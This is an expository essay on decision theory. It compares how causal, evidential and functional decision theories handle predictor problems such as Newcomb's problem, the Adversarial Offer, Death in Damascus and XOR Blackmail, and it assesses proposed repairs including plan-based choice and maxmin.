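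Ahmed is more critical of the agent. The usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that an agent shouldn't choose an act it knows will leave it worse off than a particular alternative would have. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post about Ahmed's book, he argues that whatever supports this principle for single choices also supports it for sequences. The agent that loses $15 violates the principle for sequences, since it would have been $40 better off in either state if it had taken one box and the other bet. A causal theorist can reply that nobody chooses a sequence, only the next act in it. That seems right about what the agent can do, and it is enough to defend each choice here, but the reply is less convincing if the agent learns nothing between the two choices.

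### A free $1,000

In *Frustration and Delay*, one of two boxes holds $1,000,000 and the other is empty. The agent may take box A now, take box B now, or accept $1,000 now and choose between the boxes in five minutes. Nothing relevant happens during those five minutes. A brain scan has already found one of two signatures, each of which makes the agent likely to end up with a particular box, and the organisers have put the million in the other box. Accepting the $1,000 is no evidence about which signature the scan found, and it doesn't affect which box the agent eventually chooses or where the money is.

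An agent who follows causal decision theory nevertheless rejects the $1,000. Its credences that the million is in A and in B add up to 1, so at least one of the boxes is worth $500,000 or more if taken now. The agent treats the choice it would make after a delay as something to predict. If the scan is right 99 times in 100, the agent expects a 1 per cent chance of getting the million after a delay, and so values delay at $10,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. It rejects the $1,000 whenever the scan is more than 50.1 per cent accurate.

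This follows from the theory, although it looks like a misreading. Choosing the better-looking box later isn't one of the agent's present options. If it accepts the money, it leaves the choice to its future self, which it knows will probably pick the empty box. It knows the same about its present self, but the causal rule excludes that from the value of a present option. So delay isn't worth $1,000 more than choosing now, even if the agent will have the same beliefs in five minutes and will therefore rank the boxes as it does now. In a passage that *Frustration and Delay* quotes, Joyce confirms that the theory assesses future acts by their "current news values", much as an evidential theorist would.

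The defence from new evidence can't help here, because the agent expects to learn nothing in the five minutes. Joyce's reply to the merchant's coin toss doesn't work either. He said that a man who is evenly divided about Death would be paying for a chance he thinks he already has. Here, though, the agent that refuses the $1,000 is the one giving up money for a gamble it could have had anyway. Letting the agent's credences settle first wouldn't help either. Whatever its credences are, at least one of the boxes is better than delay, so no resting point gives delay a positive probability.

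### The Frustrater

*Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Spencer and Wells, gives a better-known case of this kind. Spencer and Wells reject the usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem but defend the conclusion on other grounds. In their case, an agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes hold $100 between them, which a reliable predictor called the Frustrater has divided as follows.

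| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Take B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Take the envelope | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Whatever the agent believes, the expected values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more. The causal agent therefore leaves the envelope and takes a box, which will probably be empty. (With a coin that the Frustrater couldn't foresee, it would win an average of $50.)

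Spencer adds an earlier choice and calls the result Two Rooms, though Solomon also uses the name Two Doors. The agent chooses between a first room, where it receives $35, and a second, where it faces the Frustrater. An agent that knows it follows causal decision theory expects to take a box in the second room and find it empty. If the Frustrater almost never errs, that room is worth close to nothing. In Spencer's more modest example, the agent has a credence of 0.4 in each box having been predicted and 0.2 in the envelope, and expects to take the predicted box four times in five when the Frustrater has predicted a box. The second room is then worth 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = $26. In either case the agent takes the $35, although it could have taken $40 in the second room.

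Spencer thinks this violates a principle that causal theorists should accept: a rational agent should always prefer a decision in which some option is sure to pay a certain sum to one in which every option pays less. Extra options can't harm someone who will choose well among them. Spencer accepts that a causal agent, who expects to choose badly, is sensible to choose the first room, but he thinks it is a mistake to be an agent who needs protection from their own choices.

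The agent's behavior is harder to excuse in Two Rooms than in the case with the bets, where the earlier and later selves disagreed about which pair of choices was best. In Two Rooms, if the agent thinks the boxes are equally likely to hold the $100, both selves value choosing the second room and then either box at $50, and choosing the second room and then the envelope at $40. The agent still takes the $35, even though both selves agree that all of these options are better.

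### Solomon's reply

Solomon thinks the attraction of the envelope comes from aversion to risk, which has nothing specially to do with predictors. He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which an agent counts an option's worst outcome in full and then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. A cautious agent might square the chance. Suppose that its credence that the Frustrater predicted the envelope is 0.5, with 0.25 for each box. Box A then pays at least $50 with probability 0.75 and $100 with probability 0.25, so its value is

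50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25

Box B has the same value, and the agent prefers the envelope. If it expects to have this preference, it also prefers the second room to the $35. With the same weighting, the value of pressing Egan's button falls from 104.5 to about 99.3 for Paul at his starting credences, so he doesn't press it.

Solomon doesn't claim that such caution is rational. Causal theorists who think it is can take the envelope, while the others can dismiss its appeal as a familiar error. Solomon admits that the second group has no similar explanation for Two Rooms, because it isn't obvious that a dislike of risk makes the $35 look like a poor choice.

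The first group has a difficulty too. The more confident the cautious agent is that it will take the envelope, the safer the boxes look. If the Frustrater is right nine times in ten and spreads his errors evenly, an agent that is sure of taking the envelope values each box at 45.25 and would rather have a box. Solomon calculates that its credences settle at about 0.85 for the envelope and 0.07 for each box, where it values all three options equally. He suggests that these might also be the probabilities with which the agent will actually choose. But then it has about a 13 per cent chance of leaving the second room with nothing, and its own cautious standard values that room at only about $30, so it takes the $35 after all.

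Greater caution can remove the problem. If the agent raises the chances to the fifth power instead of squaring them, then when it is sure of taking the envelope, each box is worth about 38.7 to it, less than the envelope's 40. It can therefore settle on the envelope and enter the second room. But if the Frustrater never errs, an agent that is sure of taking the envelope knows that each box holds exactly $50, so it prefers either box to the envelope's $40 however cautious it is.

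Risk aversion does not stop the man from turning back once he is on the road. Aleppo and Damascus have the same best and worst outcomes, so at even credences he is indifferent between them whatever his attitude to risk, and a cent is still enough to make him turn round.

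## Which changes to the theory stop the losses, and what do they cost?

A dislike of risk doesn't stop the man from turning his camel round, so a causal theorist who wants to avoid such losses has to change something else. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several changes that might protect the buyer in their Adversarial Offer. A good change should make the buyer refuse the seller's offers without leading him to worse choices in other situations.

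### Choosing a whole plan in advance

The buyer loses $0.20 for certain because he judges Tuesday's choice differently on Monday and on Tuesday. He could avoid the loss by committing to a choice on Monday, but people can't bind themselves at will. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore imagine changing the theory so that the agent always carries out the plan it would have committed to earlier. They call this policy-CDT, where CDT stands for causal decision theory.

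On Monday the buyer has four plans. He can pay to cancel the sale, or he can refuse and then buy box 1, box 2 or nothing. Buying nothing beats paying $0.20 whatever the seller predicted, so he never pays, and the Dutch book fails. But he still buys a box. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so on Monday he values at least one of the boxes at $1.50 or more, and his best plan is to buy it. He therefore loses $0.25 on average instead of a certain $0.20. In the single offer he has only one decision to plan, so he still buys a box.

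A plan made before the seller's prediction would protect the buyer, because she would respond to it. But it is hard to say how far back the planning should start. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent that decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor scans its brain, and on Saturday it faces Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent follows the plan it would have committed to before its first decision. On Thursday, a commitment to take one box would still affect Friday's scan, so the agent takes one box on Saturday. Without the peppermint offer, its first decision would be Saturday's, and it would take both boxes.

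A causal theorist can hardly accept that the right choice in Newcomb's problem depends on whether the agent had to decide about a peppermint before the prediction. The choice in the Adversarial Offer would depend on this too, since a buyer who faced such a decision before the seller's prediction would plan to buy nothing.

It is also unclear whose choices a plan should cover. Oesterheld and Conitzer suppose that the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision, and that the couple share a bank account, beliefs and a decision theory. If her plan can't include his choice on Tuesday, she will pay the $0.20.

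Schwarz describes a case in which the best plan recommends acts that don't maximise expected utility. An agent can go through a left-hand door to a box containing $7, or through a right-hand door to a black box and a white box, of which it may take one. A psychologist has predicted which of these two it would take, and has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other. If the agent has no idea which box she predicted, it values the plan of going right and taking the black box at $5, and the same for the white box, so its best plan is to go left for $7. But if it simply went right, it would take one of the boxes and almost certainly find $10.

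### Judging each option by its worst case

Another repair drops the assumption that the buyer has one exact credence in each state, since he may have no good reason to settle on one. He could keep several sets of credences, calculate each option's causal expected value under every set, and judge the option by its lowest value. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler studied this rule, known as maxmin, in 1989.

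Suppose the buyer keeps two sets of credences. In one, the seller predicted box 1 with probability 0.75 and box 2 with probability 0.25. In the other, the probabilities are reversed. The expected gains in dollars are as follows.

| | She probably predicted box 1 | She probably predicted box 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −0.25 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Buy box 2 | 1.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
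| Buy neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

He buys neither. Since he expects to decline on Tuesday, he has no reason to pay on Monday either.

In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes. Suppose one of his sets of credences gives the opaque box a 0.2 probability of being full, and another gives it 0.8. At worst, taking one box is then worth $200,000 and taking both is worth $201,000. An option that is better in every state is better under every set of credences, so its worst case is better too.

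The rule also handles the ticket on the man's survival. If Death is right nine times in ten, the man might keep two sets of credences, one giving 0.9 to Death being in Damascus and the other giving 0.1. The lowest expected value of each city is then 10. A $1 ticket that pays $5 on survival lowers that value to 9.50, so he declines it. He buys the $11 ticket, which raises it to 10.10, but that ticket gains ten cents on average against a Death this accurate.

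Such an agent even has a reason to randomise. A fair coin that the seller can't predict gives the buyer an expected gain of $0.50 under both sets, so he tosses it. The man in Damascus would pay the merchant up to 40 for a toss that Death can't foresee. If he valued his arms at less than 40, he would therefore give them up for the toss too, which Schwarz thought a causal theorist should refuse to do.

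The protection depends on which sets of credences the agent keeps. The buyer declines a box only if some set gives it less than a one-third chance of being full. If his sets all gave each box a chance between 0.4 and 0.6, he would expect to gain at least $0.20 from each box and would buy one. The sets in the table are the credences he would have after learning which box he was going to buy. A causal theorist needs a reason to keep them that doesn't treat the choice as evidence about the boxes.

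Using two sets of credences has a drawback even when nobody makes predictions. Suppose a machine the buyer knows nothing about has put $3 in one of two boxes, and each box costs $1. With the same two sets as before, he would refuse to buy either box on its own. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should always accept one of two complementary bets like these. An agent with a single set of credences does, and the seller exploits this. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite the philosopher Seamus Bradley, who argues that agents with several sets should reject the principle, and that doing so lets them avoid Dutch books of another kind.

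The worst-case rule never selects an option that is worse than another in every state, and Soares and Levinstein think this is sometimes a mistake. In their Death on Olympus, the man can also climb a mountain. He would slightly rather die in a city than climb and survive, but if he dies at the top he can talk with the gods. On the scale used here, climbing is worth 50 if Death is on Olympus and −0.1 if Death is elsewhere. Each city is worth 0 if Death is there and 100 if he isn't, so both cities are better than the mountain wherever Death is. Yet if Death never errs, those who climb get 50 and those who go to a city get 0. Every causal theorist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because doing so is better in every state has to turn down the mountain for the same reason.

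### Treating the choice as evidence

An evidential decision theorist declines the ticket and the boxes, and also climbs the mountain. But evidential reasoning creates other problems.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put a million in one of them only if she predicted that the agent would take just that box on seeing the million. Before he looks, the evidential theorist would pay to commit himself to taking only that box. Once he sees the contents, his choice is no longer evidence about them, so he takes both boxes. The predictor probably foresaw this, so the million probably isn't there.

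*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2023) describes an agent that pays to stay ignorant. The experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent gives them $1. An evidential agent knows that it will take both boxes if it learns the contents and one box if it doesn't, so it pays. If the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, the agent would pay up to $599,000. Like the causal buyer on Monday, it pays to prevent a choice it expects to make later, but unlike the causal buyer, it would learn something before making that choice.

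Soares and Levinstein use a case called XOR Blackmail to show that a predictor can extract money from an evidential agent too. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. He writes to her only if either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or she has termites and won't pay.

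When the letter arrives, paying is evidence that the house is sound. The evidential theorist therefore compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, and pays. The causal theorist refuses, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. Homeowners who pay have termites just as often as those who refuse, and they also lose $1,000 whenever their house is sound and they get the letter.

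Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case in which the evidential agent predicts only himself. A prisoner's captors have tossed a coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red nine times in ten if the coin landed tails and one time in ten if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red however the coin landed. He then forgets the round, and he knows that he always makes the same choice. If he doesn't pay, seeing red gives him a credence of 0.9 that he will be tortured. If he pays, he may be looking at a light he rigged earlier, so his credence is lower, about 0.87 in a version they work out in full. The evidential theorist pays to have the lower credence, although paying does nothing to prevent the torture.

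Evidential theorists often point out that they do better on average in Newcomb's problem. Weatherson (2024) answers in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?* with a game in which evidential theorists do worse than some causal theorists. The player sees how a fair coin lands, but a demon doesn't. The player announces Up or Down, and the demon guesses how the coin landed. He has already predicted, almost infallibly, what the player would announce after each result. If the announcement surprises him or gives him no information about the coin, he guesses at random. The player's payoffs are as follows.

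| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone announces Up. After tails, the better announcement depends on what the demon expected. If the demon expected Up, he guesses at random, so Up brings an average of 34 and Down an average of 22. If he expected Down, he guesses heads when he hears Up, which brings 40, and tails when he hears Down, which brings 44. The evidential theorist assumes that the prediction was right, so he compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down and announces Down. His announcements therefore reveal how the coin landed, and he gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

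Gallow's version of causal decision theory in effect adds up the figures for each announcement. Up scores 34 + 40 = 74 and Down scores 22 + 44 = 66, so the player always announces Up. The demon learns nothing, and the player averages 127. Other causal theories differ here; Arntzenius's, for example, gives the same answer as the evidential theorist's.

Weatherson doesn't offer this as a refutation of evidential decision theory. If the payoff were below 60 instead of 400, the evidential theorist would do better on average, yet that payoff doesn't affect the choice after tails, the only choice on which the theories differ. He concludes that evidential theorists can't consistently use average winnings to refute their rivals. This seems right, but the argument from the two boxes doesn't rest only on such comparisons. The causal buyer pays for something when he could have kept his money, whereas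 Weatherson's evidential player earns less than he might have.

### Asking what the decision procedure should output

An agent that follows functional decision theory is meant to decline the boxes without paying the blackmailer. As with the merchant's toss, the agent supposes that its decision procedure gave a different output, both in itself and in the mind of an accurate predictor.

The man in Damascus therefore expects to die whichever city he chooses, so when the journey costs a dollar, he stays home and saves the money. He would gain nothing from using the ticket. On Oesterheld and Conitzer's reading, a buyer who follows the theory declines the boxes. The homeowner refuses to pay the blackmailer because the output of her decision procedure can affect when she gets a letter but not whether she has termites.

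Arbital discusses a broader family called logical decision theory, and gives a fuller answer for Damascus. The man should first ask how Death decides whom to warn. Death can't warn everyone who is about to die, because some people would escape if he did. Arbital considers two rules under which Death warns a person only if the warning would lead to that person's death the next day. Under Rule K, a person he hasn't warned may still die, while under Rule L, he spares anyone he can't warn in this way.

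Suppose that each day a fatal accident awaits the man in Damascus with probability 1 in 10,000, and that one awaits him in Aleppo with the same, independent probability. Under Rule K, if a man who would flee when warned has an accident awaiting him in Aleppo, Death warns him, and he flees there and dies. If one awaits him only in Damascus, Death stays silent and he dies at home. His daily risk is therefore about 2 in 10,000. A man who would stay when warned dies only from accidents in Damascus, so his daily risk is 1 in 10,000 and staying is the better policy.

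Under Rule L, the man's best response to a warning is to go to the safest place available, perhaps beside a good hospital. He will still expect to die there, because Death wouldn't otherwise have warned him. But few accidents can kill someone in such a place, so Death will rarely be able to warn him, and will spare him on other days. If the man doesn't know which rule Death follows, he has to assign a probability to each.

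Both policies make Death's warning less likely, but neither improves the man's chances once Death has given it. A causal theorist will object that the man has already been warned. Schwarz makes this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* with an ordinary case of blackmail. Someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and will never face such a choice again. The functional theorist may refuse, because a blackmailer who predicts well seldom blackmails people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks this is insane advice for someone who is already being blackmailed, though he admits that he can't prove it from premises his opponents would accept.

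In his stranger case, Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing even if he is miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, he might never have been born. The theory therefore tells him to have children, and he is miserable, while a causal theorist has none and is happier. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* answers that this comparison is unfair because the case gives followers of the two theories different prospects, and that the result is reversed if the father was a causal theorist. This is a fair reply to the claim that functional agents do worse, but it doesn't make the reason for having children easier to accept.

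Schwarz's most serious objection is that the calculation requires the agent to suppose that its decision procedure gave a different output. The procedure is a mathematical function, so this is like supposing that 7 + 5 were 13. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false supposition of this kind, so the agent could derive any result. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that they have no full account of such suppositions, or of when two procedures are similar enough to count as one. Their examples avoid the difficulty because it is clear in each what ought to change. The theory gives good answers to the offers in these examples, but without such an account it can't give definite advice in general.

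### Changing nothing

A causal theorist can also keep the theory as it is. Schwarz says he knows of no case in which causal decision theory, properly spelled out, gives a problematic verdict. He admits that the theory, spelled out this way, gives no clear answer in some problems. But a theory of rational choice need not provide a rational choice in every problem, just as a theory of equations need not provide a solution to every equation.

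On this view, losing money to a predictor doesn't prove that someone is irrational. Decision theorists have long accepted that irrational people sometimes do better. For example, a blackmailer leaves alone people who would ruin themselves to spite him. XOR Blackmail supports the causal theorist, because evidential theorists pay $1,000 when they could have thrown the letter away. If being exploitable refuted a theory, it would refute evidential decision theory too.

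The payment of $0.20 on Monday also has a defence. In a case by Ian Wells, an evidential agent pays to restrict its own later choices and is certain to end up poorer than a causal one. Ahmed replies that the comparison is unfair because the two agents have different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson rejects this reply, pointing out that causal and evidential agents also have different beliefs about the boxes in Newcomb's problem. But if Ahmed's reply works for the evidential agent, it also works for the causal buyer, who pays on Monday only because he knows what he will do on Tuesday.

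It doesn't excuse what the causal buyer does on Tuesday. Isaacs and Levinstein explain that in Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can say that critics compare the wrong people. Among agents whose opaque boxes have the same contents, those who take both boxes do better. The causal buyer can't use this defence for buying one of the seller's boxes. If the seller is right about three quarters of the causal buyers for whom she predicted box 1, those buyers lose an average of 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $2 = $0.25, and would have done better to buy nothing. The same holds for those for whom she predicted box 2. Only buyers she expected to decline do better by buying, and she has little reason to expect a causal theorist to decline.

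Oesterheld and Conitzer also find it odd to accept Dutch books as arguments for maximising expected utility, as many philosophers do, but ignore them when they count against causal decision theory. A causal theorist can avoid this charge by relying on other arguments for expected utility, such as the representation theorem, which derives the rule from simpler conditions on preferences.

Isaacs and Levinstein remark that any sensible theory is optimal by its own measure, so the best objection to one is a case that makes its measure look foolish. Their example of a prisoner who pays for better news is meant as such a case against evidential decision theory. The two boxes seem to be one against causal decision theory. The buyer pays $1 for a box he values at $1.50 or more, knowing that as soon as he has paid, he will agree with the seller that it is worth 75 cents.
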